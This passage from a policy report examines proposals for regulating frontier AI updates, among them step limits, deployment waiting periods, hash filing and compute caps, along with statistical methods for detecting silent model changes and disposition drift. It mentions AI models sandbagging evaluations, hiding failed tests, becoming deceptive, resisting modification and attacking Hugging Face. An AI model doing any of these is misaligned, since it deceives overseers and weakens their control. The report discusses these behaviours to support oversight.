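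This trigger depends on whether the last conclusion still holds, so it applies equally to a model changed in one release and one changed in a thousand updates. A verifier outside the company makes that decision. But the trigger would work only if the verifier learned of the changes. Although the bill entitles the verifier to access records, staff and systems on request, a verifier that had not heard about a small update would not know to ask.

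The bill covers related models much more broadly in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and by default the order would also cover any version made by changing the model's weights, including by fine-tuning or merging it with another model. The order would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A developer could not avoid the order by renaming or lightly retraining the model, and nobody would have to show that the change was small.

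### A limit on the growth of capabilities

Of these bills, the draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a step limit. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them, and to stay within those limits. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

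A limit on the rate of capability growth avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Fifty updates that each raise capability by 2% would use up the same yearly allowance as one release that is 2.7 times as capable as the last. But a limit on the rate can still allow large steps. If the rule allowed fourfold growth in a year, a company could double its model's capability every six months, or it could release nothing for eleven months and then release a model four times as capable as the last. The second option is the kind of jump that small steps are meant to avoid. To prevent it, CAISI would have to set the limit over short periods or cap each step as well.

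This power doesn't come with a number, a unit of capability or a reference checkpoint, and the draft's wording suggests that companies might propose their own figures. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check but are a worse guide to what a model will do.

A more immediate difficulty is that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. But the Secretary of Commerce's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, so the companies would not be the only ones to see changes as they happened.

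Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The definition of a new model matters even more under a licensing law. If every update needed approval, a product like Composer could not change every five hours, but if no updates did, a developer could get approval for a modest model and then improve it indefinitely.

### What rules about models miss

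Most of these laws use training compute to decide which models to cover. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this measure is becoming less reliable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which the rules cover. They describe several "non-model gains", which are improvements in capability that don't come from a better underlying model.

One way to make a model more capable is to use more computing power on each answer. With such a technique, a Qwen model with four billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. A model of that size is well below the thresholds for systemic risk in the EU and frontier models in the US. Another way is to add tools and scaffolding. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to discover a zero-day, a previously unknown security flaw. Once someone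 publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. A third way is to give the model restricted assets, such as classified data, which the developer may never have been able to use in testing.

The objection applies more strongly to the thresholds than to the duties that follow. The EU's code already lists additional tools and greater computing power at the time of use as reasons to reassess a model, and adding a feature can count as a substantial modification under the FRONTIER Act. But those duties apply only to developers whose models have met the threshold, and the July bill would let the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶ figure but not lower it. If better methods made smaller models dangerous, the government would need new legislation to bring them under the act.

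Continual learning adds a further problem, which *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) calls a possible "nail in the coffin" of model-based regulation. If every user has a separate model, as in the example of the million assistants, an audit done before release would soon be out of date for all of them. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a developer removes racial bias from a model, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually brings the bias back. The agent changed the model without knowing how to test it, and the developer, who knew how, no longer controlled it. Under the EU's guidelines, the agent would not become a provider, because everyday use would take far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

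The obvious alternatives also have weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules about harmful uses can be as burdensome as rules about models, and often more so. Regulators could oversee a company's general conduct instead of each product, but Wilf-Townsend points out that continual learning weakens this approach too, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work.

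There is also a good case for keeping rules about models. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so regulators have few places to look. Most products built on these models don't advance what AI can do, so a regulator that examined each product would waste most of its effort. The underlying model also still matters, because a complex scaffold often gains more from a better model. Limiting the model therefore limits what people can build with it, though not by a predictable amount. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this and want to add other rules to those about models, such as oversight of the cloud services that run the models.

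They also suggest a more practical standard for testing. It is becoming impossible to establish the highest capability anyone could ever get from a model, so evaluators could estimate what a person with given resources could achieve with it in a given time. The same estimate could also show when a model needs re-evaluation. If a new tool let an amateur with $1,000 do what had previously required a skilled team, the developer would have to evaluate the model again, even if its weights had not changed.

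For systems that learn from each user, Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers let their models change. For example, a developer might let an assistant learn a user's vocabulary and files but block updates that affect its refusals. This would leave the duty with the developer, which has the expertise. But it would depend on separating these kinds of learning technically, which nobody can yet guarantee, and checking each copy would mean monitoring what people teach their own assistants.

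## The 2026 proposals for waiting periods before a new model is used

AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, so each gain in capability can speed up the one after it. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law to slow this loop. A company that had trained a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

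The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a general power to control the pace of frontier development. It is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and Amodei doesn't want to ban that. The wait would restrict only new models, and only their use in making later models more capable. A company could still test a new model, use it for safety research or sell it during the wait.

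A step limit restricts how far a model may change, and a waiting period sets how soon that change can contribute to the next one. Both rules depend on knowing when there is a new model.

### "Significantly greater" than which model?

Amodei's wording requires a comparison with an earlier model, but he doesn't say which one. Anthropic's 14-day trial applies to each new frontier model, but it's unclear whether an update to an existing model counts as a new one.

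Suppose a developer trains one model continuously and saves a checkpoint every night. The model's score on some capability scale rises by one point a day, so checkpoint 100 scores 100. The regulator requires a 60-day wait before the use of any checkpoint that gains at least 20 points. If the developer compares each checkpoint with the one from the night before, the gain is always one point and no checkpoint has to wait.

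The result is different if the developer compares each checkpoint with the last one cleared for research. If that is checkpoint 100, checkpoints 101 to 119 need no wait, but checkpoint 120 can't be used until day 180. Checkpoint 120 then becomes the reference, so every checkpoint up to 139 is less than 20 points ahead and can be used immediately. On day 200, checkpoint 140 completes its wait and the limit rises to checkpoint 159. The developer's research model therefore advances by 20 points every 20 days, which brings back something like separate generations. The model is 41 to 60 days old while in use, so the threshold shortens the average wait by about ten days.

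### Filing a checkpoint's hash with an auditor

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a waiting period tied to an exact checkpoint. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and files it with an outside auditor. For the next X calendar days, the developer may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the developer can't pass off a newer checkpoint as one that has completed the waiting period.

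The waiting period, X, would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as problems that arise in swarms of agents, on long tasks or through memory. Even now, 10 days might be too short for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations.

With X set at 60, the developer in the example could use checkpoint 140 on day 200 and checkpoint 141 the day after. Nobody would have to decide how much the two differ. But the developer would have 60 checkpoints in testing at any time. It could reduce the work by filing one a week, but its research model would then be 60 to 66 days old.

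Capability still determines which models the rule covers. The rule applies to a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, at any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. It also sets a minimum level of capability to avoid burdening developers of harmless models. Developers that wrongly claimed a family was not covered would face a penalty, but Wang doesn't specify what it would be.

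Small gains add up under this test, because a model that isn't covered never completes a waiting period and so can't become the reference for the next model.

Once a family is covered, all its checkpoints must wait, even those only a little better than the reference. A model in continuous training is a single family, so it would stay covered from then on and the 20-point jumps would disappear. Read literally, the rule would also require the developer to stop using checkpoints 101 to 119 on the day the family became covered, unless it had filed their hashes at least 60 days earlier. A careful developer would therefore file the hash of every checkpoint from the start.

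#### Why training does not count as use

Under Wang's rule, a developer may continue training a checkpoint's weights during the wait. Otherwise it would have to stop training for X days after every filing. Wang considered also blocking training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it. If training were blocked, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, because they would lose training time with each one. Researchers would also continue to find better algorithms in the meantime, so the next round of training could produce a larger jump.

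Training and use are harder to tell apart when a model learns by carrying out the company's own research tasks, because each task is both. An auditor could look at what the company does with the results. If the company puts code the model wrote into its other systems, or bases an experiment on the model's findings, it is using the model, even if the same work also updates the weights.

#### What "sufficiently similar" would have to mean

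Wang mentions that the wait could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the developer eventually deploys. A model in continuous training has no final checkpoint, and a wait that ran from the first would soon be over for every later version. The similarity option is more flexible, since a developer could make a trivial correction without restarting the wait.

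A deployed checkpoint could safely inherit the filed checkpoint's waiting period only if the filed checkpoint's test results, for propensities as well as capabilities, were still true of it. Showing that little training had been added would not be enough, because the fine-tuning experiments found large changes in behaviour after very little training. The developer would also have to compare the deployed checkpoint with the one it filed and tested. If resembling the previous night's version were enough, checkpoint 141 could inherit the wait of checkpoint 140, checkpoint 142 could inherit it from 141, and by day 200 the newest version would need no wait.

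Wang's preferred rule avoids this judgement by accepting only an exact match. But a hash of the weights does not cover the notes, tools and standing instructions that a company gives the model. A company could make a cleared checkpoint much more useful for research by improving the software around it, without filing anything.

#### The exception for safety fixes

Under exact matching, a repaired model has to wait like any other. Wang therefore allows the auditor to release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for use only in responding to a specific incident. For example, a newly patched model might be able to counter damage that a harmful model is already causing. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time.

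Routine repairs don't qualify for the exception. If a developer found that its research assistant had begun to hide failed tests, and trained the fault away, the corrected version would still have to wait. In the meantime, the developer could return to an older checkpoint without the fault that had completed its wait, much as OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o. Keeping the exception narrow therefore does little harm when a good older version exists. Developers could easily abuse a broad exception, because the same training run can repair a fault and add new capabilities.

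### Limits by age, by relative capability and by a fixed level

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed much longer delays. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a model nine months behind the newest would have a time horizon 5.7 times shorter. A 60-day wait would make it about 1.5 times shorter, and a 14-day wait only 1.09 times.

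Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) distinguishes two ways to define a deployment lag. A company could use only models that are at least X months old, or it could use any model no more capable than those it had trained X months ago. The paper also considers a freeze, which sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research. The table applies each rule to nightly checkpoints, with a 60-day lag and a freeze at 120 points.

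| Rule | Checkpoints allowed for research on day 200 | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for significant gains over the previous night | Up to 200 | Capability |
| Wait for significant gains over the last cleared model | Up to 159 | Capability |
| Filed hash | Up to 140 | Date of filing |
| Lag by age | Up to 140 | Date of saving |
| Lag by capability | Any that score 140 or less | Capability |
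| Freeze | Any that score 120 or less | Capability |

A waiting period based on age is the simplest of these to apply to a model in continuous training, provided that age is counted from the date of each checkpoint. Lifland and colleagues' wording refers to models that have finished training, which a continuously trained model never does. If age were counted from the original pretraining run, even the newest checkpoint would count as old nine months after that run, however much the model had learned since.

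Under a lag by capability, a developer could repair an old checkpoint and use it the same day without an emergency exception, as long as the repair didn't raise its score above the limit. The drawback is that the rule provides no time to discover a change in propensity. A checkpoint that had become deceptive overnight could be used immediately if it was no more capable than before, whereas an age limit would allow 60 days to notice the change.

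The freeze has the firmest reference point because the permitted level stays at 120 until the regulator raises it. However, measurement errors would cause problems near that limit. If scores varied by three points between tests, a developer could test several checkpoints that were slightly too capable and choose one that happened to score 119. A freeze also has the same weakness with propensity as a lag by capability.

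### Limiting research compute instead

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The cap would apply to all such work in a given period, whether it produces one large release or a new checkpoint every night, so no one would have to decide when a new model exists.

The company would log its computing jobs, converting time on different chips into a common unit. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose. Capabilities work would include improving algorithms, generating training data, training more capable models, and using internal AI agents to support any of these. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities work. An outside auditor would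 check the result.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The proposal also counts the computing power used to answer customers as capabilities work if the answers feed back into training, which matters for products like Composer. If the company in the example trained on all its customers' interactions, capabilities work would take up about 70% of its computing power. To meet the 20% target, it would have to learn from only a small sample of those interactions or do much less other research.

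How much a cap would slow progress depends on how much research relies on computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute fell from 66% to 20% of the total and labour stayed the same, progress would continue at about 58% of its former rate. The slowdown would probably be greater in practice, because AI labour runs on the same chips. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's 80%, because the company probably expanded its research compute as well. This larger role for compute suggests that a cap would be more effective.

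*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a stronger result with a different model, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. The model assumes that experimental compute drives improvements in algorithms, which rules out the case that most worries supporters of a cap, a runaway in which better software produces still better software without more hardware.

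Barnett (2025) is more sceptical. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimates the computing power needed to develop each, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. However, the evidence concerns individual innovations, and a company with a smaller total budget would also have to choose which ones to pursue.

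Lifland and Dean think compute caps are about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when models do more of the research. They consider the choice close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

### How much time the rules would buy

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress accelerates as AI automates AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay is still longer than the wait, presumably because slower research also delays later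 models.

Lifland (2026) estimates the delays to earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide ranges.

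The two analyses are reasonably consistent but not independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. In the example of nightly checkpoints, a 20-point threshold reduced the average lag from 60 days to about 50, and comparing each checkpoint with the previous one reduced it to zero. The actual delay therefore depends heavily on what counts as significantly greater, which Amodei has not yet defined.

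In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Anthropic's recent decision to postpone a pretraining run by six weeks would have much less effect, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland estimates from modelling that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the postponement if Anthropic's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

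Amodei has suggested that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would add less time than that. Its effect also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which Lifland and colleagues consider an advantage of a lag. If AI accelerates research greatly, the rule slows it considerably, and people who doubt this will happen should expect the rule to be little burden to them.

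### Who bears the cost

A company that waits while its competitors don't will do its research with a weaker model than it could have used. A law would put American companies under the same delay, but not Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at about four to eight months, but they estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if US development stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, the US would still be ahead after a delay of 126 days.

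Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI takes over more research, extra chips can increasingly do the work of extra researchers. Parrack also considers how the argument could fail, for example if export controls broke down or if China pooled its chips and the US did not. A 60-day wait seems to sacrifice little compared with an advantage of that size. That would be harder to say of the years of delay that Lifland thinks are necessary, which Lifland accepts would probably require an agreement with China.

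Some critics would start the wait at a model's public release. Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) proposes requiring companies to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* would likewise let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. These rules could reveal more faults than a private wait, because a long public trial exposes a model to far more situations than a company's own tests.

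Waiting periods would suit frequent updates badly, however. No version of Composer would have reached 90 days unless Cursor had kept old versions available. Some models may also be too dangerous to release but valuable for safety research. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post warns against delaying public release unless development and internal use are delayed too, because otherwise the company keeps advancing with models that nobody else can use.

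### Judging capability and research use

Any rule that refers to capability requires someone to measure it before the company knows whether it has to wait. The result may be unclear. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that one evaluator could reasonably have called the gain over the previous model significant and another unproven. Companies might also train models to underperform on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning a model on research tasks to bring out its full ability, and by having AI auditors check the company's work for signs of such training.

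Auditors would also have to judge what a model is being used for. Helping to design a new training algorithm is clearly capabilities research, but fixing a fault in a data pipeline could help both safety and capabilities. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Wang's rule avoids much of this difficulty by forbidding almost all internal use during the wait, but this also delays useful safety work. A compute cap requires the same kind of judgement, and Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define capabilities work precisely.

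Public dates are easier to check than capabilities. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues for calendar rules partly because everyone can see when a company releases a frontier model. A wait before internal use has no public starting point, because outsiders may not know that the company has saved a new checkpoint.

Filing a hash would show that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, but not that the company had left it unused since then. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors would therefore need a verified account of the company's computing power even to enforce a waiting period. Without one, the company could run the new model on chips that nobody was monitoring.

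## How outsiders can notice that a model has changed

Most people outside an AI company can't inspect its chips, logs or checkpoints, so they can only send a model questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known early attempt in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They put the same questions to the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had served in March and June of that year. On one task, judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

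Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The default guess had changed, but neither version was checking for divisors. The original paper had also reported a sharp fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' test counted these as errors.

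Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and on this larger set the June version's accuracy was 51%, down from 84%. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked. The drop matters to anyone relying on the model, but a model that stops showing its reasoning may still be able to solve the problem.

Models still change without a change of name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a moving alias, which is a name the provider can point to a newer version. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

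### Testing for any difference at all

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to test whether an interface still serves a given model. A provider can change a model's output without retraining it, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save money (quantization) or by adding a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-written (a watermark).

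The auditor first collects two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from the interface and one from a reference. For an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, the auditor can produce the reference answers by running the published weights on their own computer. For a closed model, the auditor has to use answers saved from the interface earlier. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia, and each source continued each passage about ten times, writing up to 50 tokens each time.

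The auditor then compares every pair of continuations of the same passage and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Some mismatch is normal, since even two continuations from the same model usually differ. The test statistic is the average count within the first sample, plus the average count within the second, minus twice the average count between the two. Suppose continuations from the same sample match at 12 positions on average. If continuations from different samples also match at 12, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and if they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

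To check whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the continuations randomly between the two samples, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

With ten continuations per passage, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. Its power was much lower for 16-bit weights, which differ only slightly from the 32-bit originals. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia passages. This is encouraging for outsiders, who usually don't know what a provider has been training on.

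In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies offering Llama models. The test cost less than $1 per endpoint and flagged 11 of them as different from Meta's weights. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one or two would be flagged by chance. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

A flag shows that the model's output has changed, but not whether the change matters. The test doesn't distinguish a watermark from a loss of refusals, and running it on Wikipedia passages wouldn't detect a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests.

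### Tests that need only one token

Newer tests get more information from each answer. Zhu and colleagues' Rank-based Uniformity Test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, takes one answer per prompt from the interface and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the interface's answer using the local model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Because the test needs the local model's probabilities, outsiders can use it mainly on open-weight models.

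Some interfaces also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. These figures show how close the alternatives were to the chosen token, which an ordinary answer does not reveal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token many times and test whether the average log probabilities have changed since the last check. They use averages because identical requests can return slightly different figures. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only as long as the provider reports log probabilities.

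*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does without them and uses only the first token of each answer. Such a test depends heavily on the choice of prompt. If a model always begins its answer with "Yes", a small change to the weights probably won't be detectable, but if it is evenly split between "Yes" and "No", the same change may shift the split enough to measure.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the statistic from Model Equality Testing to an agent's choice of tools. The auditor presents the same situations repeatedly and records which tool the agent picks. Because the list of tools is finite, enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the agent picks each tool. This comes closer to measuring propensity because the choice of tool matters, as when an agent responds to a full disk by either asking its user or deleting files.

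A monitor that can detect one step of fine-tuning would be very useful against silent updates. On a product like Composer, it would raise an alert every five hours, with each update. As with KL divergence, the size of the signal is a poor guide to its importance, so outsiders would know when to examine the model but would still have to work out what to look for.

### Measuring a change in disposition

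The *Calibrated Instrument* tests for specific changes. Its author is Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Jerry Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model turns down access that its task doesn't require, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Another model rewrote each question in six ways, giving 180 probes for each tendency. The test also includes 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate AI model classified every answer as aligned or not.

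To estimate the noise, Jerry Kaplan had each version of a model answer every probe twice. Both sets of answers come from the same version, so any difference between them is due to chance. On self-interest, this difference was typically about three percentage points. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. An auditor who wants more precision should therefore write more questions before looking for a better classifier.

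Jerry Kaplan then altered models by known amounts to check the measurement method. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The version trained only on correct answers served as the reference, which separates the effect of bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

When all the advice was harmful, Qwen's rate of aligned answers on self-interest was 12 points below the reference. Qwen also complied with 38% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for the unmodified model. On self-interest, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen and 8 to 11 for Llama, which started further from a perfect score. On harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, which is too coarse for most safety purposes.

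A single overall score would have missed the change. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, the combined score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. An 18-point fall in one of seven equally weighted scores lowers the average by less than 3 points. The 18-point figure was probably too high, because the run was small and Jerry Kaplan picked out self-interest for its large effect. The 12-point result came from new questions.

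The most troubling result is that reasoning before answering can hide a change in the model. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning on was 1.2 points below the reference, a difference the test could not distinguish from zero. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points below the reference. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference, and the reasoning was rarely misaligned.

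A reduction in reasoning, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, could therefore expose a change that happened months earlier, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's reduction did. Jerry Kaplan recommends testing models with and without reasoning, but outsiders can do this only if the provider lets them turn it on and off. The experiments used two small models, and reasoning may hide changes more or less well in larger ones.

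### How many prompts a small change takes

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of test prompts, and an auditor wants to know whether an update has raised this to 3%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen false-alarm rate and power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, n is about 3,800. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 2.5%, would take about 13,800, because halving the difference roughly quadruples n.

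The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which six versions of one question are not. In Jerry Kaplan's data, this kind of overlap multiplied the variance by up to three. In the worst case, the auditor would need more than 11,000 prompts per version instead of 3,800. Extra prompts also don't remove every source of error. The same unmodified model gave readings up to 3 points apart on different servers, three times the change the auditor is looking for.

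Repeated testing makes false alarms common. If an auditor tests an unchanged model every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor will get an average of 2.6 false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one. To bring that yearly chance down to about 5%, each test can have only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which raises the number of prompts needed to about 8,400 per version.

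It is cheaper to repeat the test with fresh prompts after each alarm and act only if the second result points the same way. The chance of a confirmed false alarm is then about 6% a year. Because a real change has to show up twice, the chance of confirming it in any one week drops to 64%, but a lasting change has about a 95% chance of being confirmed within three weeks.

Which earlier version an auditor compares against matters even more. If the harmful rate climbs from 2% to 3% in 50 equal weekly steps, each step is 0.02 percentage points. An auditor who compares each week with the week before would need about 7.7 million prompts per version to detect one step. Comparing the final version with the first still takes 3,800 prompts per version, but it is possible only if someone kept the first version or saved its answers.

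### Three faults that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that ran the models, whose weights had not changed.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers. The second occasionally made a model produce a token that made no sense in context, such as a Thai or Chinese character in an English answer. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes gave wrong results when the software picked out the most likely next tokens.

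Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve its users.

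Outside testers would also have had trouble detecting the problem at first. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a sample of 250 answers would contain about two from them. At 16% it would contain about 40, which a statistical test might well detect. But the misrouting tended to persist for the same user, so an auditor with a single account might have reached only the correct servers, while the thousands of people using Claude for their own work reached both.

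Complaints alone are poor evidence that a model has changed, because people also complain about models that haven't. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from the usual level of complaints. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal that a model has become more willing to help with something dangerous.

Users received worse responses even though the weights were as capable as before. A step limit that measures training or weights would not have detected this. That is reasonable if the limit exists to prevent dangerous gains, but evaluators who test through a faulty server may underestimate a model, which would make the next step look larger than it is.

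### Pinned versions, change logs and hashes

Customers can often "pin" a model by requesting a dated version instead of an alias that switches to newer versions. Outsiders can use the pinned version as a reference checkpoint, sending the same prompts to the old and new versions on the same day. It also stays available long enough for a proper test of capability, which may take weeks of trying different prompts and tools. However, providers eventually retire old versions, and users of consumer apps usually can't choose a dated version.

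A provider that puts a date in a model's name promises only that the weights will not change. The 2025 faults were in the servers, so pinning a dated version would not have prevented them. An auditor who has saved old answers can use a statistical test to check whether a pinned version still behaves as it did.

Change logs reduce the number of tests an auditor has to run. An auditor who tests only after each of six announced updates in a year has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 93% for one who tests every week. Auditors can also use a log to help decide what to test. But the developer decides what to announce and how to describe it. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-4o contained no hint of the sycophancy, which the company itself had not recognised. Any gain in capability that a developer claims in a log still needs a test to support it.

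A hash filed with an auditor, as in Wang's waiting-period proposal, identifies the exact weights but does not describe what the model can do or tends to do. People who see only the model's answers can't compute the hash, so someone also has to confirm that the servers are running the filed version. *DiFR* proposes a way to check this from the output. The model picks each token partly at random, but an auditor who knows the random seed can use a trusted copy of the model to predict what the server should have written. This requires access to the weights, which for a closed model means working with the company.

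### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, several AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access". In an earlier, more limited pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a single month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

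Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that external testing shortly before a release is not enough, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the final checkpoint exists. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development than the checkpoint outsiders would normally have tested.

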